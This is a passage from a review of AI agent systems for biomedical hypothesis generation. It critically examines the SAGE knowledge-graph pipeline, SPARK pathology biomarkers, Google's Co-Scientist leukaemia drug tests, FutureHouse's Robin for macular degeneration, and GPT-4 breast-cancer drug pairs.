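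This is the best evidence that the right kind of mechanism raises the odds of clinical success. Knowledge graphs should therefore give more weight to a link between a gene and a disease that comes from human genetics than to one that comes from their names appearing in the same abstract.

But most genes with genetic support will probably never become drug targets. For type 2 diabetes, Minikel and colleagues found that marketed drugs target 4 of the 19 genes that cause inherited forms (21%), but only 3 of the 862 genes found in studies of the general population. Some of the rest may be untried opportunities, since companies have pursued only about 1% of all genetically supported pairs of gene and disease. Minikel and colleagues also didn't consider whether a drug should activate or block its target, because most databases don't record whether a variant increases or reduces a gene's function.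 The HNF1B proposal would therefore have counted as supported in either case.

The comparison is also retrospective. Researchers usually discovered the genetic support after the drug programme had begun, so the figure shows that supported programmes did better, but not what would happen if companies chose targets this way. *Mendelian randomization as a tool to inform drug development using human genetics* raises this objection to earlier estimates. King, Davis and Degner (2019), in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, tested whether genetic evidence predicted later successes and found that it did for single-gene diseases.

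Language models have made such retrospective studies much larger. The Virtual Biotech, which a Stanford group published in *Science* in 2026, is a team of agents organised like a company, with a "chief scientific officer" that assigns work to specialists. Scripps AI Enablement's *The Virtual Biotech*, a summary of the preprint, reports that more than 37,000 agents read and annotated the outcomes of 55,984 clinical trials. The system then compared these outcomes with data on where in the body each drug's target is active. Drugs whose targets are active in only a few cell types were 40% more likely to advance from phase 1 to phase 2, 48% more likely to reach phase 4 (the studies that follow approval), and had a 32% lower rate of adverse events.

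The pattern makes biological sense, because a drug that acts on few kinds of cell can do damage in fewer places. But it is still an association, with the same weakness as marker B. Targets of this kind may be more common in diseases where trials succeed more often anyway, or among newer drugs that companies test more carefully. Errors in how the agents read the trials could also affect the pattern. Random errors would mostly shrink the differences, but a tendency to read ambiguous results on familiar drugs as successes could create a false difference.

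The same system also analysed a failed trial of vixarelimab, an antibody that blocks one receptor for inflammatory signals. The drug had limited efficacy in ulcerative colitis. The agents proposed that related signals could take over from the blocked one, and suggested a broader biomarker for choosing which patients to enrol. The developers write on their page, Stanford's *The Virtual Biotech*, that the system's analyses need further testing. Because this is a hypothesis about a predictive biomarker, testing it would require a new trial that gives the drug or a placebo to patients both with and without the marker.

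## SAGE, from a graph path to a survival curve

SAGE combines both remedies in one program, whose agents start from a path in a knowledge graph, write a hypothesis with a clinical endpoint, and run the survival analysis. Researchers can immediately check the biomarkers it proposes on a retrospective cohort, which they cannot do with the one for vixarelimab.

Nasser and colleagues built SAGE for computational pathology, in which software measures features on slides of stained tumour tissue, such as how many immune cells lie at the tumour's edge. Pathologists make these slides routinely, so a useful measurement from them would be cheap.

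### A graph with endpoints in it

SAGE's graph draws on 1,650 sources, about 1,000 of them papers on bladder cancer and 650 on computational pathology. A program cuts the text into overlapping pieces of about 1,500 tokens (words or parts of words), and GPT-4o-mini extracts triples from each piece. For every triple, the model records the type of each entity, the passage that supports the relation, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. The program drops triples that score below 0.5.

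The program merges different names for the same thing by turning each name into a list of numbers and joining two nodes if their lists have a similarity of at least 0.9, where 1 means identical. If several papers report the same relation, it adds up the weights.

The finished graph has 41,053 nodes and 56,338 relations. Hetionet has slightly more nodes but forty times as many relations. A node in SAGE's graph has 2.7 relations on average, so many links probably rest on a single passage. However, SAGE has an entity type for clinical endpoints, so a path can run from a gene to overall survival, whereas Hetionet's drug-repurposing paths end at a disease.

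Nasser and colleagues checked a sample of 200 triples. The cited passage supported 99% of them, and the relation and its direction were always right. SemRep's strict precision was 55% on a different test, so extraction seems to have improved a great deal. Entity types were less accurate, with 64.6% correct at first and 82.5% after the researchers refined their categories. They don't say whether people or a model did the checking.

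This audit compares each triple with its passage, so it can't show whether the passage is true, how many relations the model missed, or whether the merging step joined things that are different. For example, it wouldn't catch a merge of A-FABP and E-FABP, two proteins whose names differ by one letter. Nasser and colleagues call the graph "expert-curated" in a caption, but the experts supplied search keywords and GPT-4o-mini wrote the triples. They also say that distinguishing between clinical endpoints, which the system depends on, remains a problem.

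### Scoring the paths

When a user asks a question, an agent searches the graph for paths, and the program gives each path four scores:

logic = similarity between the question and the path written out as a sentence

relevance = 1 − average distance between the path's entities and the disease topic

novelty = average over the path's entities of −log(entity's relations / all entities' relations)

surprise = sum over entity types of p × log(p / q)

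In the last formula, p is the share of the path's entities that belong to a given type, and q is that type's share of the whole graph. The program rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and takes their weighted sum.

Take two invented paths to overall survival:

famous gene – drives – immune infiltration – predicts – overall survival

obscure gene – drives – lipid uptake – predicts – overall survival

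Suppose the famous gene has 400 relations, immune infiltration has 500 and overall survival has 900. Each relation counts once for each of its two entities, so the total for the graph is 112,676, and the average in the novelty formula is 5.3 for the famous gene's path. If the obscure gene has 3 relations and lipid uptake has 20, the average for the obscure gene's path is 8.0. If the averages for all the candidate paths run from 4.8 to 8.8, the rescaled novelty scores are 0.12 for the famous gene's path and 0.80 for the obscure gene's path. Both paths contain a gene, a process and an endpoint, so they have the same surprise score.

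| Score | Famous gene | Obscure gene |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Relevance | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Novelty | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| Surprise | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Total with equal weights | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Total with weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

Nasser and colleagues give novelty and surprise more weight than logic and relevance, but they don't publish the weights. In this example, modestly more weight on novelty and surprise is enough to rank the obscure gene first.

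The tilt is reasonable because language models favour famous genes and a graph search can counteract that. But no score uses the confidence of the links or the number of papers behind them, although the graph's weights already include both. A path of three links that GPT-4o-mini extracted once each, with a confidence of 0.5, is scored the same way as a path that fifty papers support. The novelty score even favours some extraction errors, because a misspelled gene that the program failed to merge will have only one relation and look extremely novel.

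The logic score measures how similar the path's wording is to the question's, not whether the path is logical. "M activates N" and "M inhibits N" can therefore get similar scores, because they are worded much alike.

Nasser and colleagues intend the surprise score to favour paths that connect different fields, but the formula doesn't do this reliably, because it gives the highest score to a path made up entirely of the rarest entity type. Suppose 30% of the graph's entities are genes, 10% are endpoints and 5% are image features. A path with one of each scores 1.07 before rescaling, while a path through three image features scores log(1/0.05), or 3.0.

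### From path to hypothesis

An "ontologist" agent explains the best paths in words, and a "scientist" agent, running on GPT-5, uses the explanation to fill in SAGE's template for a testable hypothesis. The scientist agent doesn't see the paths themselves. Nasser and colleagues chose this design to save computing. It made prompts 57.5% shorter than in a version where every agent saw everything, but the novelty score fell from 8 to 7 out of 10. If the ontologist agent misreads a link, no later agent can check the explanation against the graph. The design also makes it hard to tell whether the hypothesis depends on the graph, the question Okonkwo and colleagues investigated by scrambling paths.

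At this point a researcher can review and edit the hypothesis. Another agent then expands it, which can make it worse. One early hypothesis was that men with bladder cancer die sooner if they have high ADRM1 activity and few immune cells in the tumour. The refined version requires high ADRM1 activity, a large share of connective tissue and few immune cells at the tumour's margin. It also predicts a stronger effect when certain genes for connective tissue and exhausted immune cells are active, and in patients with diabetes.

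Nasser and colleagues present this as an improvement in biological coherence, but it also shrinks the patient group quickly. In a hypothetical cohort of 300 men, where each condition independently halves the group and one in five men has diabetes, three conditions leave about 37 men. Requiring the active genes leaves about 19, and requiring diabetes leaves about 4, which is too few for a meaningful survival analysis.

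A feasibility agent is supposed to catch such problems before anyone runs an analysis. It scores each hypothesis on four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Suitable data exist, with enough patients and the needed variables | 35% |
| The analysis tools are mature and available | 25% |
| The reasoning is sound and the hypothesis could be proved wrong | 25% |
| Computing needs and timeline are realistic | 15% |

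The agent looks these things up in gene-expression archives, the ClinicalTrials.gov registry and software repositories, which is much better than asking a model whether data probably exist. But three of the criteria, which together make up 75% of the score, measure convenience. A hypothesis with an obvious confounder could score 75 out of 100 if the data and tools were available, while a hypothesis about which patients benefit from a drug would lose points if no cohort had comparable untreated patients. The check therefore steers SAGE towards questions that an existing cohort can answer, and no criterion measures whether the answer would change a patient's treatment.

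### Three critics and 150 old ideas

Three more agents judge novelty. A "prover" argues that the hypothesis is new, a "verifier" looks for earlier work that reports or contradicts it, and a "judge" weighs the two. All three can search six literature databases, and each gives a score from 1 to 10. If the standard deviation of the scores is above 1.0, as with 8, 7 and 5, the agents debate for up to three rounds. The final score is the average of the three.

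Nasser and colleagues tested this on 150 proposals from the history of science, 30 in each of five categories. The categories ranged from breakthroughs, such as CRISPR gene editing, to "specious" claims, such as STAP, a supposedly simple way of making stem cells that *Nature* published in 2014 and then retracted.

| Critics | Accuracy | Score gap between breakthroughs and specious claims |
|---|---|---|
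| One | 56.0% | 1.12 |
| Prover and verifier | 75.3% | 4.18 |
| All three, no debate | 81.3% | 5.02 |
| All three, with debate | 91.3% | 6.78 |

Most of the rise from 56.0% to 91.3% came from adding critics. The debate accounts for ten percentage points, or 15 of the 150 proposals.

To prevent leakage, the critics could search only literature published before a cut-off date. But SAGE's agents run on versions of GPT-5, which were trained years after most of these discoveries, so the training data may have included evidence of which ideas succeeded.

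The cut-off dates are a second problem because they differ between categories. The cut-off was two years before publication for breakthroughs, the year of publication for incremental work, and after the retraction for specious claims. The critics found an average of 0.3 contradictions for breakthroughs, 6.2 for incremental work and 8.7 for specious claims, so a program that only counted contradictions could have sorted many of the proposals. For STAP cells, the verifier found eight papers refuting the claim. The full system failed on one specious claim, which, like any new hypothesis, had no explicit refutation in the literature available to the critics.

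A second test is more relevant because it used 30 hypotheses that SAGE had written. The critics' scores correlated with expert scores at 0.91, which is surprisingly high given that the experts in *InsightPro* agreed with each other at only 0.57. Nasser and colleagues don't report how many experts took part or whether they had seen the critics' scores.

### Ten runs against a plain model

If the graph and the agents help, SAGE should write better hypotheses than a language model given only the question. Nasser and colleagues asked three systems, ten times each, for a new hypothesis connecting genes with tertiary lymphoid structures in bladder cancer. An ensemble of language models scored the hypotheses for novelty. SAGE averaged 7.3 (standard deviation 1.0), an agent system that searched the web averaged 7.1, and a single call to ChatGPT 5.1 averaged 7.0 (standard deviation 0.7).

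A gap of 0.3 is well within chance. The standard error of the difference is

√(1.0²/10 + 0.7²/10) ≈ 0.39

so the gap is smaller than one standard error. If it were real, it would take about 130 runs of each system to have a good chance of detecting it. Nasser and colleagues call the scores "broadly comparable", which is fair.

The SAGE paper also reports that SAGE's hypotheses averaged 2.4 references, against 6.0 for the plain model, and treats this as a sign of efficiency. However, these references are papers that the scoring ensemble retrieved during evaluation, so their number is a poor measure of the effort that went into writing the hypotheses. A low number could mean that the hypotheses were unusual, or that the ensemble judged their novelty on little evidence.

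The comparison covered only novelty, because the other two systems can't run a survival analysis. But researchers could have tested ChatGPT's ten hypotheses on the same cohort to see how many held up. Without that test, we don't know whether starting from a graph makes a hypothesis more likely to be true.

### FABP5 and lymphoid aggregates

FABP5, also called E-FABP, is a protein that transports fatty acids inside cells. Tertiary lymphoid structures (TLS) are dense clusters of immune cells that form in chronically inflamed tissue and resemble the follicles of a lymph node (van Rijthoven, Obahor and colleagues, 2024, *Multi-resolution deep learning characterizes tertiary lymphoid structures and their prognostic relevance*).

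SAGE's showcase hypothesis predicts that bladder cancer patients with both high FABP5 activity and few TLS-like clusters have cancer in their lymph nodes more often and die sooner, while patients with low activity and many clusters do well. The critics gave it more than 7 out of 10 for novelty, and SAGE rated its feasibility as high.

The coding agents turned this into a plan. They divided the patients in TCGA-BLCA, the bladder cancer part of The Cancer Genome Atlas, by FABP5 activity and number of clusters, then ran a Kaplan–Meier analysis, a log-rank test and a Cox model. Nasser and colleagues report that patients with high FABP5 and few clusters had significantly worse overall survival than patients with low FABP5 and many clusters, and also had a higher risk in the Cox model.

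Neither the article nor the supplement gives the group sizes, the hazard ratio or the p-value in its text. They also omit the cut-offs for "high" and "few" and any result for the lymph nodes, which were half of the prediction. Another SAGE hypothesis, about the immune signal CXCL13, has hazard ratios of about 0.62 for progression and 0.64 for death, p-values below 0.01 and a warning from the agents that outside validation is necessary. The critics gave it 4 out of 10 for novelty, and the papers they found included *Tertiary Lymphoid Structures are Linked to Enhanced Antitumor Immunity and Better Prognosis* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). Of the two hypotheses, the supplement therefore gives these statistics only for the more familiar one.

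The paper also doesn't report how many hypotheses the agents tested before this one. The prompt for the ten-run comparison asked for exactly this kind of hypothesis, so FABP5 may have come from one of those runs. If it did, and several of the other nine failed, its p-value needs a correction for multiple testing.

A bigger problem is that Nasser and colleagues compare only the extreme groups. Dividing patients by two features gives four groups, and they describe the survival of only two. The invented figures below show the percentage of patients who would be alive after three years if FABP5 had no effect.

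| | Many clusters | Few clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Low FABP5 | 60% | 40% |
| High FABP5 | 60% | 40% |

Comparing high FABP5 and few clusters with low FABP5 and many clusters still gives 40% against 60%. The two survival curves would separate clearly, but the clusters alone would produce the whole gap.

This could well have happened. Researchers already knew that patients with these clusters tend to do better. *Presence, Subtypes, and Prognostic Significance of Tertiary Lymphoid Structures in Urothelial Carcinoma* found that, among 580 surgical patients with bladder cancer, those whose tumours contained TLS had longer disease-free survival, although the association disappeared after adjustment for other factors. There is less evidence for FABP5. *Oncogenic role and potential regulatory mechanism of fatty acid binding protein 5* used a web tool that draws on the atlas's data, and it lists nine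 cancers in which high FABP5 activity was associated with shorter overall survival, but bladder cancer isn't among them.

Two checks would settle much of this. One is to compare patients with high and low FABP5 who have similar numbers of clusters. The other is the random-gene comparison that Venet and colleagues recommend, which here could mean repeating the analysis with each of 1,000 random genes in place of FABP5 and counting how often the curves separate just as widely.

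Earlier research on the protein found the opposite of SAGE's prediction. Saizonou, Lascombe and colleagues stained 210 bladder tumours for it in *Concomitant decrease of E- and A-FABP expression predicts worse survival* (2024). Low levels were more common in patients whose lymph nodes contained cancer (14 of 27, or 52%) than in the others (33 of 183, or 18%). Median survival was 53.8 months for patients with high levels and 29.3 months for those with low levels.

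This doesn't refute SAGE's hypothesis. Saizonou and colleagues measured the protein, while SAGE used gene activity, and the two often differ. Three quarters of the tumours they studied had not invaded the bladder muscle, whereas those in the atlas had. The protein also stopped predicting survival in their whole cohort once they adjusted for stage and other factors. Still, a search for "E-FABP" and "bladder cancer" would find this paper, and Nasser and colleagues don't mention it. The verifier was meant to look for contradicting work, so it either missed the paper or didn't count it.

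Measuring the clusters could also introduce a bias. TLS develop mainly at the edge of these tumours, so van Rijthoven and colleagues excluded atlas slides that showed no normal tissue next to the tumour, which left 345 bladder slides. If SAGE's analysis included the rest, some patients may have few clusters only because their slide came from the middle of the tumour. Nasser and colleagues don't say how they handled this.

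Finally, the atlas is a popular data source, so many of the 1,000 bladder cancer papers in SAGE's graph probably used it. Testing a hypothesis from those papers on the same patients partly reuses the data that suggested it. A cohort from another hospital would avoid this overlap.

### Is the biomarker "clinically actionable"?

Nasser and colleagues describe the FABP5 result as "statistically supported", biologically interpretable and "clinically actionable". The result is partly interpretable, since a doctor can understand a gene's activity and a count of immune clusters. But the hypothesis doesn't explain why a fatty-acid carrier should matter more when immune clusters are scarce. The supplement also omits the graph path behind the hypothesis, so a reader can't check the mechanism link by link. Making that check possible was the main reason for using a graph.

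The claim that the result is "actionable" is harder to defend. At best the result is prognostic, so it gives a doctor no reason to choose one drug over another. About half the patients would also fall into the two middle groups, which the published result does not cover.

The clusters might become actionable by themselves. According to van Rijthoven and colleagues, TLS are associated with a better response to immunotherapy in several cancers. *Germinal Center–Like Tertiary Lymphoid Structures Mark Immune Responsiveness and Enable Checkpoint Immunotherapy* (Yin, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same connection for bladder cancer. But that would make the clusters a predictive biomarker, which SAGE's analysis didn't test for.

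Nasser and colleagues are more careful in their impact statement. They write that SAGE is not meant for clinical decisions or recommendations about individual patients, that its sources may be biased, and that every hypothesis needs expert interpretation and independent validation before clinical use. These caveats describe the FABP5 result better than "clinically actionable" does.

### SPARK and the other hospitals

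Another team working on pathology biomarkers did carry out independent validation. *An agentic framework for autonomous scientific discovery in cancer pathology* (Trost, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents SPARK, which has no knowledge graph. OpenAI's o1 receives a description of what software can measure on a slide, such as the position, shape and type of each cell, and proposes measurements that might predict survival. One idea was to measure how much connective-tissue cells vary in size within successive zones of the tumour. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then writes code for each idea.

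SPARK generated 618 ideas, of which 475 passed the checks on efficiency and reliability. Those 475 ideas gave 2,368 measurements. Trost and colleagues removed near-duplicates, which left 1,115, and used 729 of these to predict survival.

For most cancers, the researchers chose promising measurements and their cut-offs in one atlas cohort, then applied the same cut-offs to patients from other sources. In lung adenocarcinoma, a common lung cancer, those patients came from two large American screening trials and two German hospitals. The researchers adjusted for clinical factors, corrected for the number of tests, and excluded measurements that shifted between hospitals because of staining differences. Dozens of measurements per cancer type held up in the new patients.

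| | SAGE's FABP5 result | SPARK's survival results |
|---|---|---|
| Source of ideas | Knowledge graph and language models | Language model and a list of measurable features |
| Number of ideas tested | Not reported | 729 measurements |
| Cut-offs | Not reported | Chosen in one cohort, applied to others |
| Correction for repeated tests | Not reported | Yes |
| Patients | One cohort of about 400 | More than 5,400 in five cancers |

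Trost and colleagues had hoped that SPARK would find a single measurement to explain why tumours spread. None did, so they added those 118 ideas to the general search for predictors of survival. They also analysed a separate breast cancer dataset of 625 patients, but had no outside cohort to test on and called the analysis exploratory. SAGE's showcase result also lacks a test on an outside cohort.

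Their results don't show that the ideas were especially good. Trost and colleagues invited five pathologists and researchers and one medical student to submit ideas for lung adenocarcinoma, and each of the six submitted at least one that predicted survival. Many features of a tumour probably reflect how aggressive it is, much as the expression of most genes reflects cell division in breast cancer. Testing arbitrary measurements of the same slides would show how much SPARK's reasoning contributes.

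A simple model combining some of SPARK's measurements could predict from a slide whether a colorectal tumour had faulty DNA repair, which doctors consider when choosing immunotherapy. In one independent cohort, the model scored a tumour with the fault higher than one without it 93% of the time. Laboratories can already test for the fault directly, so the benefit would be a cheaper first screen.

All 18 patient cohorts were retrospective, and all the tissue came from operations, although doctors often have only a small biopsy. Trost and colleagues want prospective tests before anyone uses SPARK's measurements to guide care, and trials with drug-response data for any marker meant to predict response. *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (2026), a review that grades such systems, also argues that a good result in several retrospective cohorts doesn't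 establish that a biomarker proposed by an agent will work in new patients.

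## Hypotheses that reached laboratories and trials

SAGE and SPARK tested their biomarkers on patients whose outcomes hospitals had already recorded. Few systems go further, to a prospective test, which is a new experiment or trial of a hypothesis already stated. In *Evaluating Agentic Bioinformatics through Function, Evidence, and Validation* (July 2026), Phuc Pham and Truong Son Hy mapped 109 systems that use language models for biological analysis and found that seven had reached this stage.

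### Five grades of validation

Pham and Hy grade validation from V0 to V4. The right-hand column applies the grades to the earlier example of drug X and epilepsy.

| Grade | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| V0 | An idea or plan, with nothing shown to run | A paragraph on why X might prevent seizures |
| V1 | At least one step that runs | Code that looks up the proteins X binds |
| V2 | Enough detail for someone else to replay the analysis | The code, data versions and settings |
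| V3 | Scientific checks suited to the claim | A comparison with a simpler method, or a test on outside data |
| V4 | A prospective test of the system's own output | A new experiment that gives X to animals with epilepsy |

Most of the 109 systems were at V3 and none was at V0. The grades are cumulative, so a team that tests a drug in the laboratory but doesn't publish enough detail to replay the analysis misses both V3 and V4. The count of seven may therefore leave out some systems whose ideas somebody tested. Prospective tests were most common in protein engineering.

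A grade also applies to one claim at a time. Pham and Hy give the example of a designed peptide whose predicted shape an experiment confirms. The experiment doesn't show that the peptide binds anything or would work as a treatment. Similarly, if X calms neurons in a dish, a laboratory has tested the claim about neurons, but the claim about patients is still a hypothesis.

### Leukaemia drugs from Google's Co-Scientist

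*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes using Co-Scientist, a team of agents built on Google's Gemini 2.0, to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-growing blood cancer. One agent searches the web, reads papers and writes hypotheses. Another breaks each hypothesis into assumptions and checks them separately. A third runs a tournament in which a model compares hypotheses in pairs, and a fourth rewrites the winners.

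The tournament uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A hypothesis gains points when it wins and loses them when it loses, and the usual formula for its chance of winning is

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A)/400))

A new hypothesis starts with a rating of 1,200, so one rated 1,400 should beat it 76% of the time. Across 203 research goals, later hypotheses had higher ratings than earlier ones. But a language model in the system picks the winners, so the ratings show that the system gets better at producing hypotheses that this model prefers.

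For 11 research goals, human experts ranked Co-Scientist's output against that of three plain models, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist's average rank was 2.36, only slightly better than the 2.5 expected from random ranking. Gottweis and colleagues report that experts preferred it to the other models, but acknowledge that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

Co-Scientist searched a list of 2,300 approved drugs, and oncologists chose five of its 30 top-ranked candidates for leukaemia to test in the laboratory. Binimetinib, pacritinib and cerivastatin inhibited leukaemia cells in a dish, but pravastatin and dimethyl fumarate did not.

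Binimetinib, already used to treat melanoma, was the strongest candidate. Its IC50, the concentration that halves the measured activity of the cells, was as low as 2 nanomolar in three of the four leukaemia cell lines and much higher in a non-leukaemic line. But in an earlier phase 2 trial, binimetinib alone did little for patients whose leukaemia had resisted or returned after several treatments. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead.

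That is a reasonable way to rescue the hypothesis. But when the researchers later asked Co-Scientist which patients would suit the drug, it picked frail patients who had already had many treatments, because binimetinib doesn't interact badly with the antifungal drugs they often need. The point about antifungals is useful, but these patients sound very much like the group in which the drug had already given disappointing results.

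In the second round, the researchers asked Co-Scientist for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia and gave it no outside data or expert feedback. Experts chose three of its suggestions, and one of them, KIRA6, worked. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells cope with badly folded proteins.

| Cell line | Type | IC50 of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
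| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| TK6 | Non-leukaemic control | 180 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a was 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the control cells. That is promising, but KIRA6 harmed the control cells at a lower dose than it harmed two of the four leukaemia lines. The drug could poison a patient with a leukaemia like MOLM-13 before it did any good. A more precise hypothesis would name the type of leukaemia and include a marker to identify it.

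The team also tested seven drug combinations. Most were synergistic in MOLM-13 cells, meaning the drugs did more together than their separate effects would predict. KG-1a cells showed a mixture of synergy and antagonism. Choosing combinations is a good use for a language model because there are too many to test. A list of 2,300 drugs contains about 2.6 million pairs and 2 billion triples.

These tests didn't compare Co-Scientist's choices with other drugs. Many drugs harm cancer cells in a dish at some dose, just as many genes predict survival in breast cancer. If the oncologists had picked five drugs from the list without Co-Scientist's help, perhaps two would have worked, or none. Co-Scientist's three out of five would be stronger evidence that it helped if none had worked.

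Co-Scientist has also had some success outside cancer. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that two of the three types of drug it recommended reduced scarring in laboratory-grown liver tissue. One effective drug, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. Co-Scientist also proposed, in two days, how certain mobile pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria, and its top-ranked answer matched a discovery that a research group had made but not yet published.

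Co-Scientist relies on papers and web searches rather than a knowledge graph. Gottweis and colleagues found that giving the reviewing agent a search tool stopped the system from inventing hypotheses that seemed new but were implausible. They also note that the system draws mostly on open-access papers, rarely retrieves negative results, and can repeat the errors of a bad paper.

### Robin and macular degeneration

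In dry age-related macular degeneration, the central part of the retina slowly deteriorates, and some patients become legally blind. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse that started with only the name of this disease.

Robin first used 151 papers to propose ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test. An LLM judge compared these in pairs and ranked phagocytosis first. In this process, cells behind the retina swallow and digest worn-out material. Robin then used about 400 papers to propose 30 existing drugs that might speed up phagocytosis, and the judge ranked these too. About seven of the judge's top ten were also in the experts' top ten, compared with about three expected by chance.

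The researchers tested the five highest-ranked candidates. They treated cells with each drug for an hour, then added beads that glow once swallowed, and after three hours a machine measured how brightly each cell glowed. An agent named Finch analysed the data. One drug, Y-27632, increased phagocytosis. It blocks ROCK, an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton.

Ghareeb and colleagues traced the suggestion to a single paper in Robin's search, which had already shown that Y-27632 improves phagocytosis in retinal cells from human donors. The new part was using a ROCK inhibitor for the dry form of the disease. One set of papers reported that the drug improves phagocytosis, another that patients' cells do this poorly, and Robin connected them. Swanson's argument about fish oil had the same structure.

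After seeing the first results, Robin proposed more drugs, and the researchers tested ten. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan prescribe for glaucoma. It increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold according to Finch's analysis, but 1.75-fold according to a human analysis of the same experiment.

Both analyses found an effect in the same direction, but the gap between their estimates is large enough to matter when deciding whether a drug is worth developing. The human analyst also subtracted background light, but Ghareeb and colleagues describe the background as minimal, so that step probably doesn't explain the gap. They put the larger number in the main text and the smaller one in brackets beside it, and a cautious reader would use the smaller one, 1.75.

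The comparison between the two drugs is also uncertain. The cells received ripasudil at 100 micromolar and Y-27632 at 20, because the researchers used the highest concentration they found in the literature for each drug. Ripasudil may have done better only because its concentration was five times higher. Glaucoma drops act near the front of the eye, so a patient's retinal cells, which are at the back, may never be exposed to a concentration close to 100 micromolar.

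Robin also suggested measuring which genes change their activity in cells treated with Y-27632. The treatment tripled the activity of ABCA1, a gene whose protein pumps fats out of cells. Ghareeb and colleagues call ABCA1 a possible new drug target, but they didn't test whether it causes the extra phagocytosis or whether its activity would rise in any cell that swallows more beads.

*Nature* published the study in May 2026. The final version adds tests in primary human retinal cells, taken from people instead of a long-lived laboratory line, according to FutureHouse's update to *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025). Robin also proposed improving phagocytosis by changing the cells' daily rhythm with an experimental drug, KL001. Rodriques and colleagues believe nobody had suggested this mechanism before, which would make it a more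 original proposal than using ripasudil.

Some scientists thought the ripasudil hypothesis was obvious. Andrew White of FutureHouse replied in The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that people who call it obvious in retrospect must believe it. The hypothesis is plausible, but nobody has yet shown that the drug slows the loss of sight, and Nature Asia reports that Robin's treatments would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials.

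Robin's agents can search papers, clinical trial reports and Open Targets, a database that links genes to diseases. These sources contain some of the material found in a knowledge graph, but Robin didn't start from a path through a graph or have to follow one. Its hypothesis names a population (patients with the dry form), a drug, a mechanism and a direction of effect. The outcome is the brightness of cells in a dish.

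### Breast cancer drugs with no retrieval at all

In *Scientific hypothesis generation by large language models*, Abdel-Rehim, Zenil and colleagues (2025) used a much simpler method. They asked GPT-4 for pairs of affordable drugs that would kill MCF7 breast cancer cells but spare non-cancerous MCF10A breast cells. They describe no graph or literature search, so the suggestions came from the model's memory. GPT-4 proposed 12 pairs, none of which the researchers found in the cancer literature.

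The team scored each pair with the "highest single agent" method, which compares the pair at each combination of doses with whichever of its drugs did better alone. If one drug stops 30% of the cells from growing, the other 50%, and the pair 55%, the excess is 5 percentage points. The score is the average excess over all the dose combinations.

This is a generous standard. If the two drugs acted independently, the second would stop half of the 70% that the first missed, and together they would stop 65%. A pair that stops 55% does worse than that but still gets a positive score here.

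| Pair | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Itraconazole and atenolol | 4.83 | Not tested again |
| Simvastatin and disulfiram | 3.29 | 4.75 |
| Dipyridamole and mebendazole | 2.49 | 1.10 |
| Doxorubicin and cyclophosphamide (positive control) | 1.02 | Not tested again |
| Disulfiram and fulvestrant | – | 1.81 |
| Disulfiram and quinacrine | – | 1.53 |
| Mebendazole and quinacrine | – | 0.56 |
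| Disulfiram and mebendazole | – | −2.49 |

Three of the 12 pairs beat both positive controls, which are standard cancer treatments that GPT-4 had also chosen, but these controls were easier to beat than they sound. One included cyclophosphamide, which does little until the liver converts it into its active form, and the tests used only breast cells. Cyclophosphamide alone had no significant effect on either cell line. The other control scored −2.59, and the scoring software's developers suggest treating scores between −10 and 10 as probably additive rather than synergistic.

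The two pairs that GPT-4 picked as harmless ranked 14th and last of the 16 tested. This suggests that the model had some information about which drugs affect these cells, though two pairs are not much evidence.

GPT-4's explanations were sometimes worse than its choices. It proposed that cimetidine would help disulfiram damage the cancer cells by reducing stomach acid, but the cells were in a dish, where this mechanism could not operate. The pair scored −3.06. It also proposed that furosemide would help mebendazole by reducing sodium reabsorption, which happens in the kidney. That pair scored 0.72, a slightly positive result that can't have come about for the reason given. Rejecting both pairs because their mechanisms were incoherent would have been right for only one of them, at least by this score.

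The researchers then gave GPT-4 a summary of the results and asked for new pairs. Three of the four new pairs had positive scores, compared with five of the original 12. If the feedback had made no difference, an improvement at least this large would still happen about 28% of the time. None of the new pairs scored as high as simvastatin with disulfiram. The model mostly recombined drugs that had already worked, and three of the four pairs included disulfiram, the most toxic drug to MCF7 in the first round.

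Abdel-Rehim and colleagues argue that hallucinations, though a fault in other settings, can be useful for generating hypotheses, because a laboratory can check whether an invented idea is true. That argument is reasonable for cheap cell tests, but it would be a poor reason to enrol patients in a trial of simvastatin and disulfiram.

### Were the graphs unnecessary?

None of these three systems needed a path through a knowledge graph to produce something that worked in cells.

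| System | What grounded the hypothesis | Language model | Result in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | Papers, web searches, expert selection | Gemini 2.0 | 3 of 5 drugs, then 1 of 3, inhibited leukaemia cells |
| Robin | Papers, trial reports, a gene–disease database | o4-mini, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | Ripasudil raised phagocytosis 1.75-fold or 7.5-fold |
| GPT-4 prompted directly | The model's memory | GPT-4 | 3 of 12 drug pairs beat the positive controls |

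So a graph isn't necessary, and papers seem to have been enough for Co-Scientist and Robin. That fits the BioVerge results, in which articles improved a model's predictions and triples didn't. But the table doesn't rule out that a graph would have helped, because no team ran the same search with and without one, and the three laboratories measured different things.

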